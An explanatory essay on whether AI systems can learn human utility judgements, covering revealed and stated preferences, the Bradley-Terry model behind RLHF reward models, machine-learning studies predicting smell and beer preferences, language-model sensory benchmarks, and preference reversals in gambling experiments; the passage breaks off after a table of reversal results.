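# Can AI reproduce human utility judgements?

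## The claim, and what reproducing a utility judgement would mean

A utility judgement is a person's judgement of how good or bad something is for them. People state some of these judgements, as in a review or a survey answer, and reveal others only through what they choose. Economists and psychologists have been trying to measure them for more than a century. More recently, engineers have begun to train AI systems on large numbers of these judgements, because a system meant to serve people needs some estimate of what they want. This work is called value learning, which means building an AI system that learns what people want from evidence instead of giving it a fixed goal.

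Many people doubt that value learning can succeed. They usually argue that what is good for a person depends on that person's senses, psychology and culture, and that a machine has none of these, so it cannot reproduce the person's judgement. This reasoning combines several arguments of very unequal strength. It also leaves "reproduce" undefined, which matters because a system could accurately predict the average rating a thousand drinkers give a beer without being able to predict what any one of them will order.

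### Two kinds of utility, two kinds of evidence

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean something close to pleasure and the absence of pain. Psychologists now call this experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it. Twentieth-century economists mostly gave it up as unmeasurable and kept decision utility, the weight an option carries in a person's choices. The two can differ. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more in which the water warmed slightly. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more, yet most people chose the longer one when asked which to repeat. A system that learned only from that choice would capture people's decision utility but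 wrongly infer that the longer trial was the better experience.

Evidence about either kind comes from what people say or from what they do. A stated preference is one that a person reports, in a survey, a rating or a written instruction. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice. (Preference elicitation covers any procedure for getting at them, including questions, choices and bids.)

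Revealed preference began as an attempt to do without psychology. If coffee costs £3 and tea £2, a shopper with £12 can buy either four coffees or two coffees and three teas. By buying the four coffees, she reveals that she prefers them. The next week coffee costs £2 and tea £3, and she spends £13 on two coffees and three teas, although four coffees would have cost only £8. Her choices are inconsistent, because no fixed preference between the two baskets explains both. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to build the theory of consumer demand on this sort of consistency, with no mention of pleasure or any other mental quantity. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recount in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, can represent any set of preferences that obeys certain axioms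 of rationality. In that tradition, a utility summarises choices and carries no information about how anything feels.

What people say and what they do are both imperfect evidence of what they value. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews the attitude-behaviour gap, the old finding that people often don't do what they say they prefer. She also notes that behaviour can mislead, because a person may have had few options or may have been trading the thing they chose against something else they value.

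### Five arguments inside one claim

There are five arguments for doubting that AI can reproduce human utility judgements: a judgement depends on too many factors, a machine lacks the senses, preferences shift with mood and framing, preferences differ by culture, and there is no settled utility to find.

People who make the argument from too many factors often appeal to the authority of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI built to do the right thing without consulting humans any further would have to contain a large amount of data about what is right. He points to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and says it would not fit on a page of Python code. His 2007 essay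 *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the point with a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device that brings about any outcome its owner can specify, and uses it to wish for the mother to get farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the wish also rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

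Yudkowsky's claim is about goals that somebody writes out by hand, though readers have taken it to show that machines cannot learn what people value. He says in the same entry that complex values "require value learning" or some other scheme that consults people, and his *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". In May 2024 he added a note at the head of the 2007 essay to reject the reading that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values, a claim he said "would obviously be false". One of his own comparisons shows why something can be learned even if its description is very long. He says that specifying worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats. Machines learned to recognise cats from examples, although nobody ever wrote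 a good rule for it.

He does worry about learning from labelled examples, because they may leave some distinctions out, and a powerful system that pursues a definition with 95% of the right content might produce none of the value. This is a reason for care about what a system does with a learned function. The function can still predict 95% of someone's choices, whatever would happen if an agent pushed its top-scoring option to an extreme.

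Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi offer an older and more interesting version, in which people cannot pass on the relevant knowledge they have. Hayek argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that an economy has to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and that knowledge of particular times and places "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Polanyi starts from skills in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist knows how to ride but cannot say how she keeps her balance, and much of taste seems to be similar.

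Both arguments are stronger objections to questionnaires than to a system that learns from choices. Hayek's own remedy suggests why, since he thought that prices transmit much of this private knowledge when each buyer acts on what only she knows and so moves the price. The labour economist David Autor, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, similarly answers Polanyi by arguing that AI acquires tacit knowledge from examples and needs no stated rules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply this reply to Hayek. In their example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but machine learning on checkout records can now reverse that advantage. The example only illustrates the reply, because the paper is a theoretical one about who should control a firm's assets and does not measure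 the effect.

The senses argument resembles two arguments in philosophy. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that no objective description conveys what a bat's sonar is like for the bat, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Neither argument is about predicting ratings, and neither implies that a machine without senses would predict them badly. A wine merchant who has lost her sense of smell no longer experiences a wine's aroma, but she may still predict next month's orders very well from her records of who reorders which bottle. Only experiments can settle whether a machine without a sense of smell can predict what people will say about a smell. The answer depends on how much of the relevant information it gets from other sources, such as chemistry, written descriptions and other people's ratings.

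Framing and mood complicate utility judgements in different ways. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people, and 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with the same expected result. When the certain option was described as 400 deaths instead, 22% preferred it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such effects, along with loss aversion and anchoring, among the systematic ways in which people depart from maximising any utility. Because these departures are systematic, a forecaster can learn them and use the wording to predict how answers will shift. It is harder to say what the respondents really prefer, since the two wordings give opposite answers. Mood is difficult to account for even in prediction, because the observer usually can't see it and its unrecorded effects look like noise.

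Culture comes up most in the social sciences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw on anthropology to argue that values vary fundamentally between societies and lose their meaning outside the setting in which people live by them. If they are right, a function fitted to one population will mispredict another. This is an objection to fitting one function for everybody, but a system could still learn from each population separately. Checking whether it has done so is difficult. Li cites 2025 work by Khan and colleagues, who found that the results of survey tests of cultural alignment in large language models (LLMs, systems trained to predict text and then tuned to answer and act) depended heavily on how the testers set up the survey.

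The remaining argument is that there is no settled utility to find. It is the most fundamental, because it would apply even to a perfect learner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, and that some values are incommensurable, so a person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. There is evidence that this happens. Li describes a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people form preferences partly through their dealings with an AI system, measuring satisfaction cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want.

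Still, a person with no settled utility will give some answer when asked, and a model can predict that answer correctly or incorrectly. The argument casts doubt only on the further step from predicting an answer to knowing what is good for the person who gave it.

### How a machine learns utilities from choices

The most common starting point is a single equation, which statisticians call the logistic or Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a utility u and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability of choice:

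P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

When the utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as the gap grows. The equation is the two-option case of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, under which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The parameter β measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity their chance of choosing the better option approaches one. The equation above sets β to 1.

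Suppose that a regular at a lunch counter takes tomato soup over leek on 73 visits out of 100 when those two are on offer, and leek over pea on 88 out of 100. Solving the equation for the utility gaps gives ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, between tomato and leek, and ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, between leek and pea. If pea is set at 0, leek is at 2 and tomato at 3. The model then predicts that she will take tomato over pea, a pair nobody has observed, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95 times in 100, so it is wrong about her if she takes tomato only 60 times.

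Adding 10 to all three utilities changes no prediction, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary and the utilities cannot show whether she likes soup at all. Doubling the utilities and halving β also changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural unit, and nobody can use it to compare her enjoyment with another customer's. The equation also returns the same utilities whether the 73% describes one customer who wavers or 100 customers who each chose once, of whom 73 always prefer tomato and 27 always prefer leek.

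Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned text predictors into usable chatbots, depends on this equation. *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, traces the method to tasks where people find it hard to design a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the system to maximise. Its example is choosing between two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can pick the poem they like better, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

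An LLM writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score, which serves as u in the equation. Training adjusts this network until the equation gives a high probability to the raters' choices. If the network scores the chosen answer at 0.5 and the rejected one at 1.5, the equation gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.27, so training raises the first score and lowers the second. If the two scores swap, the probability rises to 0.73. After many thousands of comparisons, engineers use reinforcement learning to train the LLM to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original LLM. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model but still needs the preference data, as Smart and colleagues point out. Inverse reinforcement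 learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, makes a similar assumption about whole sequences of actions.

In the standard version, the reward model gets no information about which rater made which choice. It fits one u to all the choices. As in the lunch counter example, it therefore cannot distinguish individuals who waver from a population whose members disagree with each other.

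### Four levels of success

Ten people rate a smoked beer out of ten. Five love it and give it 9; five can't stand it and give it 3.

If five people answer 9 and five answer 3, the easiest thing for a model to reproduce is the average, 6, though nobody gave that answer. Reproducing the spread is harder, because the model has to produce five 9s and five 3s. Reproducing one person's judgement is harder still, because it requires knowing who gave which answer.

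Matching the spread of human answers doesn't by itself help a model predict individuals. Suppose half of people answer 9 and half answer 3. A model that answers 6 for everybody is always off by 3 points, so its average squared error is 9. A model that produces the correct mixture of 9s and 3s but assigns them to people at random is exactly right half the time and off by 6 the other half, so its average squared error is 18. The second model represents the population more accurately, but its squared error on individuals is twice as large. This is why the item mean, the average human answer to a question, is a hard baseline for models of individuals to beat, even though they should, and why a model with realistically varied answers can easily do worse.

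The last level is what a person would endorse on reflection, which philosophers call ideal preferences. One of the five who gave the beer a 3 might decide they like it after learning that the smoke is deliberate, or might be glad next morning to have refused it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to tie preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". Nobody can look up the right answer at this level. A researcher can ask again after giving people more information or time, or ask whether they stand by an earlier choice, but each answer is another judgement affected by mood and framing.

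People also sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Test-retest reliability measures how closely people repeat their own answers, often a week or two later. Suppose a person facing a set of two-way choices picks the same option both times in 80% of cases. The best possible model could be right slightly more often than that. If the person has a steady leaning on each question and picks the favoured option with probability p, the two sittings agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.8 when p is about 0.89. A model that always named the favoured option would be right about 89% of the time, so it would predict the person better than their own earlier answers do. The same applies to ratings. If two sittings correlate at 0.64, a perfect forecast of the stable part of the rating would correlate with either sitting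 at 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

A raw accuracy score therefore means little on its own. A model that scores 70% has done far better if the ceiling is 89% than if it is 100%, and in both cases the score should be compared with what the item mean would have scored. The ceiling also depends on what information the model has. If a person's answers changed because they slept badly, a model with access to their sleep record could predict part of the change. The ceiling hardly affects averages, because the inconsistencies of a thousand raters mostly cancel out, so individual inconsistency is a poor reason to doubt that a machine could match a population's mean.

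### What alignment papers use for values

Researchers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, mostly describe their work in terms of the highest level. Smart and colleagues checked what this research measures. They started with four much-cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

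They found that 79% of the 94 papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% used principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%. In 91%, the papers did not specify which humans' values the system was to follow, and only 29 papers reported how many people did the rating.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback or preferences, so the papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too. The team calls the utility figure unsurprising, since RLHF maximises a reward by construction. The readers also often disagreed. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.22. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values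 as static or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat them as static deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues claim more than their count supports when they say that adopting preference optimisation commits one to a view of human values as individual, rational and unchanging. An engineer can fit the logistic equation as a rough measuring instrument without holding that view.

The finding about whose values are modelled is harder to explain away. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices of unidentified raters estimates an average, the lowest of the four levels, for a population that the paper does not describe. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, one of the four papers that Smart and colleagues started from, was more explicit than most. In a passage they quote, it says that the procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular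 group, chiefly OpenAI's hired raters and its own research staff, and it does not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

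## Smells and beers: predicting what people like from chemistry and from text

If a machine needs senses to predict what people like, it should do worst on smells and tastes. Smell is also a convenient place to start because the judgement is simply whether something smells pleasant. How well any model could predict that judgement depends on how much people agree, both within and between cultures.

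### How far people agree about smells

In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (2022), Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues asked 225 people from nine non-western communities to rank ten smells from most to least pleasant. The participants included hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Malaysia and Thailand, farmers in the Ecuadorian highlands and office workers in Mexico City. Most earlier studies had compared city dwellers, who buy much the same perfumes and flavourings wherever they live, so those studies were unlikely to detect an effect of culture.

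Each smell came from a single kind of molecule in a pen-shaped dispenser. One pen held vanillin, which gives vanilla its smell, and another isovaleric acid, which smells of sweaty feet. Participants sniffed all ten pens and then lined them up in order. The fieldworkers asked for a ranking instead of scores because rating scales are unusual in these communities and some participants did not use numbers.

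The team then worked out how much of the variance in the ranks came from the molecule, from culture and from everything else. If everybody had lined up the pens identically, knowing which molecule was in a pen would have been enough to know its rank, and the molecule would have explained 100% of the variance. In fact it explained 41%. Culture explained another 6%, which means that knowing a person's community as well as the molecule improves a prediction of their ranking only slightly. The remaining 54% was variation among people in the same community. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

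Two checks support the low figure for culture. The researchers first simulated culture-specific tastes by swapping the odour labels the same way for everyone within a culture but differently for each culture. Culture's share rose to 41%, so the method could have detected a strong effect. They then assigned real participants to cultures at random, and culture still explained 2%, so chance alone would produce about a third of the observed 6%.

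The 54% is harder to interpret because Arshamian and colleagues calculate it as a remainder. By their own definition, it includes errors of perception and mistakes in the task, though their summary attributes it to "individual variability or personal taste". People who couldn't tell two pens apart and ranked them arbitrarily added to it, as did people with an unusual love of mushroom smells. The Maniq, hunter-gatherers in Thailand, showed no consensus even with each other, and the researchers suspected that humid weather had affected some of the pens there.

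The 54% is only an upper limit on stable personal taste, because it also includes noise. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know how closely people repeat their own rankings. If two rankings by the same person correlated at 0.7, noise would make up 30% of the variance and taste about 24%. If they correlated at 0.5, taste would make up only about 4%. Arshamian and colleagues estimate the division in a supplement and conclude that personal preference still matters to a large degree.

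The shares also depend on which smells the researchers chose. They took the ten from 476 molecules that New Yorkers had rated in an earlier study, deliberately picking some that people love and some that people hate. The average ratings of the ten were more spread out than those of 99.8% of randomly drawn sets. With ten pleasant florals, people would have agreed less about the order, and the molecule would have explained less than 41%.

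Rankings also can't show how much people like smells overall. Everybody has to use each rank from one to ten once, so a community that dislikes every smell looks the same as one that enjoys them all. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, collected ratings instead, from a total of 394 Hadza in Tanzania, Dani in Papua, Pakistanis and Scots. The four groups put eleven smells in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but they differed in how much they liked them. Fish came last in every group, yet on a scale from 0 to 100 the Hadza gave it an average of 48.5 and the Pakistanis only 14. That comparison is rough, because the Hadza chose from three answers instead of five. Familiarity explained 13.5% of the variance, with people preferring the smells they knew.

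For *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025) tested 909 people, most of them urban, in 16 regions. They measured how far each person's smell ratings lay above or below the average for all participants. Region explained 8% of these differences for pleasantness and 17% for intensity.

So a single model of which smells people prefer would lose little accuracy by ignoring culture, at least for isolated molecules. It would do worse at predicting how much a particular group likes fish. Smell may also suit such a model unusually well. Arshamian and colleagues cite an estimate that culture accounts for up to half of the variance in judgements of facial attractiveness, and the 6% for smell may not carry over to, say, moral choices either.

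### From a molecule to its average appeal

People agree about smells enough for a model to learn from their ratings. Arshamian and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the New Yorkers' ratings of the other 466 molecules. Its inputs were several thousand features computed from each molecule's structure. The model then predicted how people would rank the ten test molecules. In every culture, its ranking matched people's rankings more closely than the rankings of other people from the same culture did.

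This result is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's ranking predicts another's poorly. Two people from the same culture put about 66% of the pairs of pens in the same order, and two people from different cultures about 64%, where chance would give 50%. Anyone who predicts your ranking from your neighbour's also copies the neighbour's quirks and mistakes. If the molecule explains 41% of the variance, two people's rankings should correlate at about 0.41, while one person's ranking should correlate with the worldwide average at about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. A model that has learned only the average will therefore predict your ranking much better than your neighbour's ranking does, even with no information about you. The tougher baseline is the item mean, which here is the average rank that people gave each smell.

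Researchers in this field have long compared predictions with those of a single person. Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, trained software on signals from an electronic nose, a set of chemical sensors. It predicted the pleasantness of new odours about as accurately as a new human smeller would, for both Israelis and Ethiopians. For averages of this kind, both studies refute the senses argument. A program with no experience of smell, trained on ratings from one American city, predicted much of what hunter-gatherers on the other side of the world agree on.

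### Beer

Most foods and drinks contain many compounds, which can mask or amplify each other, so a model cannot simply add up their separate effects. *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem using 250 commercial Belgian beers in 22 styles. The team measured 226 chemical properties of each beer, including alcohol, acidity, sugars and about 200 flavour compounds. A trained panel of 16 tasters drank from black glasses, which hid the beer's colour, and scored 50 attributes such as bitterness. The team also collected about 180,000 reviews of the same beers from RateBeer, a website where enthusiasts score beers.

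They trained ten kinds of model on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75. The best was gradient boosting, which builds a prediction out of many small corrections. It starts by giving every beer the average score, say 3.4 out of 5. It then fits a small decision tree to the errors. The tree sorts the beers into groups using a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the beer contains more than a certain amount of ethyl acetate (a fruity-smelling compound made by yeast). If the beers in one group scored 0.3 higher than predicted on average, the method adds a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, to their prediction, which rises to 3.43. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors, and so on. Because a tree can use a question about lactic acid only for beers low in alcohol, for example, the method can learn how compounds work in combination.

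The researchers measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation between beers that a model predicts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average for every beer. Gradient boosting averaged 0.69 across the public review scores and 0.21 across the panel's descriptions of flavour. The gap was even wider for overall appreciation, at 0.67 for the public and 0.09 for the panel. Acidity and alcohol were the easiest attributes to predict, since the chemical measurements include acids and ethanol. A linear regression that included terms for pairs of compounds had so many terms and so few training beers that it fitted them exactly without learning a pattern that held for others. It scored −11 on the new reviews, far worse than guessing the average.

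Chemistry predicts the scores of RateBeer's amateur reviewers much better than those of trained tasters, partly because random errors cancel far more completely in an average of about 720 reviews per beer than in one of at most 16 tasters. The two groups also liked different beers, and their appreciation scores correlated at only 0.29. Unlike the blind panel, RateBeer's reviewers knew what they were drinking, and price correlated with their scores at 0.49, compared with 0.19 for the panel's. A model trained on the reviews may therefore predict a beer's reputation as well as its taste, if strong, expensive or fashionable beers have a recognisable chemistry. Reviewers also gave very low scores to non-alcoholic beers, which Schreurs and colleagues think inflated the importance of ethanol in the model.

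The researchers then tested whether drinkers would notice the effects of compounds that the model had linked to high scores. They added several of these, including ethyl acetate, ethanol and lactic acid, along with some related compounds, to a poorly rated blond beer. In a blind comparison, trained tasters significantly preferred the treated beer to the untreated one. They also preferred the treated version when the researchers left out the extra ethanol, and when the researchers treated a non-alcoholic beer. Some comparisons had only 20 tasters and others only 13, so a significant result needed at least 15 of the 20, or 11 of the 13, to choose the same beer.

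This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the beer and people's preferences changed with it. It is also encouraging that a model trained on web reviews improved beers for blind tasters. But the experiment only compared adding a whole mixture with adding nothing, so it cannot show which compound helped, or whether fruity compounds that the model had ranked low would have worked as well.

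The model would also be unreliable for designing new beers. When the researchers raised the concentration of a compound in its inputs, the predicted appreciation rose and then stayed flat however much they added, because a decision tree gives the same prediction for every value above its highest threshold. But too much ethyl acetate smells of nail polish, and too much methanethiol smells of rotten cabbage. The model couldn't learn this because breweries don't sell such beers. Yudkowsky's worry about a powerful system that pursues a nearly correct definition applies here on a small scale. The model predicts appreciation well for beers in the shops, but a program that searched for the highest-scoring recipe could choose one that smells of nail polish, since the score doesn't fall when there is too much ethyl acetate.

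### Why the model cannot order for one drinker

Schreurs and colleagues adjusted each reviewer's scores for how generous that reviewer was, then averaged them for each beer. The model's only inputs were chemical, so it predicts the same score for a beer regardless of who drinks it. Its R² of 0.67 therefore means that it explains 67% of the variance in the beers' average scores. Differences between those averages may be a small part of the differences between individual scores. If they accounted for 20% of the variance in individual scores, and disagreement between drinkers for the other 80%, the model would explain 67% of the 20%, or about 13% of the total.

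Interviewed for *Deep Beer Wins* (Loi, 2024), the researchers described appreciation as "very personal, cultural, regional" and suggested that manufacturers identify groups of consumers and brew for each. Their dataset had no information about the tasters' age or culture, but it had something more useful, which was many reviews by the same people. Just over 6,000 reviewers wrote the reviews that the team kept, an average of nearly 30 each. A model could learn from these which reviewers mark sour beers down and which mark them up. As with survey answers, predicting a particular person's ratings takes data about that person, which this study removed by averaging across reviewers.

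### What a language model knows about the senses

The smell and beer models learned from chemical measurements and human ratings of the same smells and beers. A large language model learns mostly from text. If text contains little information about sensory experience, a language model should fail on sensory questions, even when they ask only for people's average rating.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave three of OpenAI's models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the numerical codes of two colours, and asked how similar the two stimuli were. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared them with the judgements of people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli themselves. For the best model in each case, the correlation was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour,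 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a flute. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as western listeners do.

A low figure can reflect noise in the human data rather than a failure of the model. For consonants, two halves of the human sample agreed with each other at only 0.46, so the model did as well as the data allowed. Marjieh and colleagues could make this check only for consonants and pitch, for which they had collected new data, so the taste result may reflect either a real weakness in the model or noise in the human data. The taste data came from an older experiment on how often people confused ten flavours, such as sugar and artificial sweetener. Knowing that people confuse two flavours also doesn't tell us who likes which.

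Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, reached a less favourable conclusion with a different task. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. The non-sensory scales covered matters such as how emotionally arousing a word is. The sensory scales asked how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, and the action scales asked, for example, how much one experiences a flower with the torso. The researchers then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well individual people agreed with each other. The model did no worse than a person in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. All six of the sensory and action successes came from GPT-4.

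Agreement with a single other person is a low bar, so failing to reach it on so many sensory scales is a real shortfall. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the GPT models. The larger models came closer to human sensory ratings, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from each other.

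However, models may do well on valence, the scale that matters for utility judgements. Valence is how good or bad a word's meaning feels, and Xu and colleagues count it among the non-sensory features. A model can estimate fairly well how much people like roses even if it estimates poorly how strongly they experience them by touch.

Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, had trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that these two matched people more closely on scales related to vision, and they take this as a sign that additional kinds of input help. Marjieh and colleagues had looked for the same effect and not found it. In their study, GPT-4 beat the older models by 0.15 on colour, but by 0.16 on both pitch and taste, where images should not help. Both teams compared commercial models that differed in much more than whether they had trained on images, so neither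 could isolate the effect of the images.

Newer models have narrowed the gap on ratings, but the result depends heavily on how one asks. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated words on scales such as colour, touch or emotion, the best model's correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between groups of people. The study also asked for whatever came to mind about abstract words such as "justice" and sorted the answers into types. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38 on this task, against more than 0.9 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. Compared with people, the models gave too many word associations and too few feelings. The models had the information but often did not use it unprompted, so letting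 a model talk freely in people's place may be a poor way to learn what they care about.

Human ratings can supply some of what ordinary text lacks. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-4o-mini further training, without sensory input, on people's ratings of how strongly about 2,400 English words relate to eleven senses and types of action. On words outside the training set, the model's correlation with human ratings rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven. The correlation for taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues suggest that the taste examples were uninformative, since most words have almost nothing to do with taste and got ratings near zero. The training also had to resemble the test, because training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form hardly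 improved the model's ratings.

### Asking a language model which smell is nicer

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of liking itself, whereas the tests above concern words or similarity. In 175 of its 1,010 questions, the model has to choose which of two molecules smells more pleasant. The correct answers come from average human ratings in the same collection of 476 molecules that Arshamian and colleagues used. Across 21 configurations of models from six companies, 70% to 75% of the answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models gave numerical ratings instead, the best model's ratings correlated with the human averages at about 0.60, which corresponds to 36% of the variance.

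Stronger models were not noticeably more accurate. Llama 3.3, an older Meta model that came last on the benchmark as a whole, chose correctly 72% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, which came first, did so 74% of the time. With only 175 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people have written too little about how obscure molecules smell, in which case the stronger models released since then would not do much better either. Noise in the human ratings could also keep stronger models from scoring higher.

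The models seem to rely on what people have written about a substance. Makri and colleagues asked each question in two forms, one with the compound's common name and one with a code for its structure. Using names instead of codes raised overall scores by about 7 percentage points on average. A name like vanillin appears in many sentences about food and perfume, but a model given only the structure has to identify the substance or reason from the chemistry.

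This knowledge was of limited use for mixtures. When given the ingredients of two mixtures and asked to choose among four degrees of similarity, no model was right more than 35% of the time. The models mostly counted shared molecules, although mixtures with no ingredients in common can smell alike. When two mixtures smelled similar, the models were right about 85% of the time if the mixtures shared many ingredients and almost never if they shared few. Their similarity ratings correlated with people's at about 0.35 at best. Makri and colleagues cite a specialised system, trained on molecular structures and human judgements, that reached 0.78 on data of this kind. For a product like beer, chemical measurements and a few hundred rated examples are therefore likely to be more useful for predicting preferences than a large amount of text.

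Language models do much better when a mixture is a familiar food. Given a list of a food's aroma compounds, three of the configurations picked the right food from four options 80% of the time. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) builds on this strength. Because human descriptions of complex natural smells are scarce, it used a language model to write substitutes, trained a second model to link them to chemical composition, and compared the results with independent human descriptions. This comparison is essential because a system trained on the substitutes can learn only what people have already written about strawberries or coffee, along with any mistakes the language model makes in repeating it.

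## Preference reversals: when choices and prices disagree

The smell and beer models each predicted one kind of answer, a rating or a ranking. People can also show how much they value something by choosing it over an alternative or by naming the lowest price they would sell it for. If choices and prices come from the same utility, they should agree about which of two things is better. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with simple bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) and found that people often choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other.

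### One student and two bets

In one of their experiments, a college student considered two bets, which he would play on a roulette wheel for points that converted into money. The safer bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 chance in 36 of losing 100. The long shot gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances in 36 of losing 150. On average the two are worth almost the same:

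Safer bet: (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386 points

Long shot: (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 points

The student chose the safer bet all three times he saw the pair. He was also asked for the lowest price he would accept for each bet three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview record shows that he asked 400 points for the safer bet every time, and 500, 650 and then 550 for the long shot.

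His best strategy was to price each bet at what it was worth to him. After he named a price, the experimenter spun the wheel to produce a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played the bet. Someone who values a bet at 400 points but asks for 500 will turn down an offer of 450 and keep a bet worth less to him.

No utility function can produce both the student's choice and his prices. His choice implies that the safer bet has more utility for him than the long shot. His final prices imply that the long shot is worth exactly 550 points to him and the safer bet exactly 400. Since he would rather have 550 points than 400, the long shot must have more utility, which contradicts his choice. Risk aversion doesn't explain the contradiction, because it would lower his price for the long shot as well as his willingness to choose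 it.

He could also lose points because of this inconsistency. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. He would then have 150 fewer points and neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

### How common reversals are

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments of this kind. In the table, a predicted reversal means choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher, and an opposite reversal means choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher.

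| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price | lowest to sell | highest to buy | lowest to sell |
| Stakes | imaginary | imaginary | real |
| Choices of the safer bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Predicted reversals, as a share of those choices | 83% | 51% | 56% |
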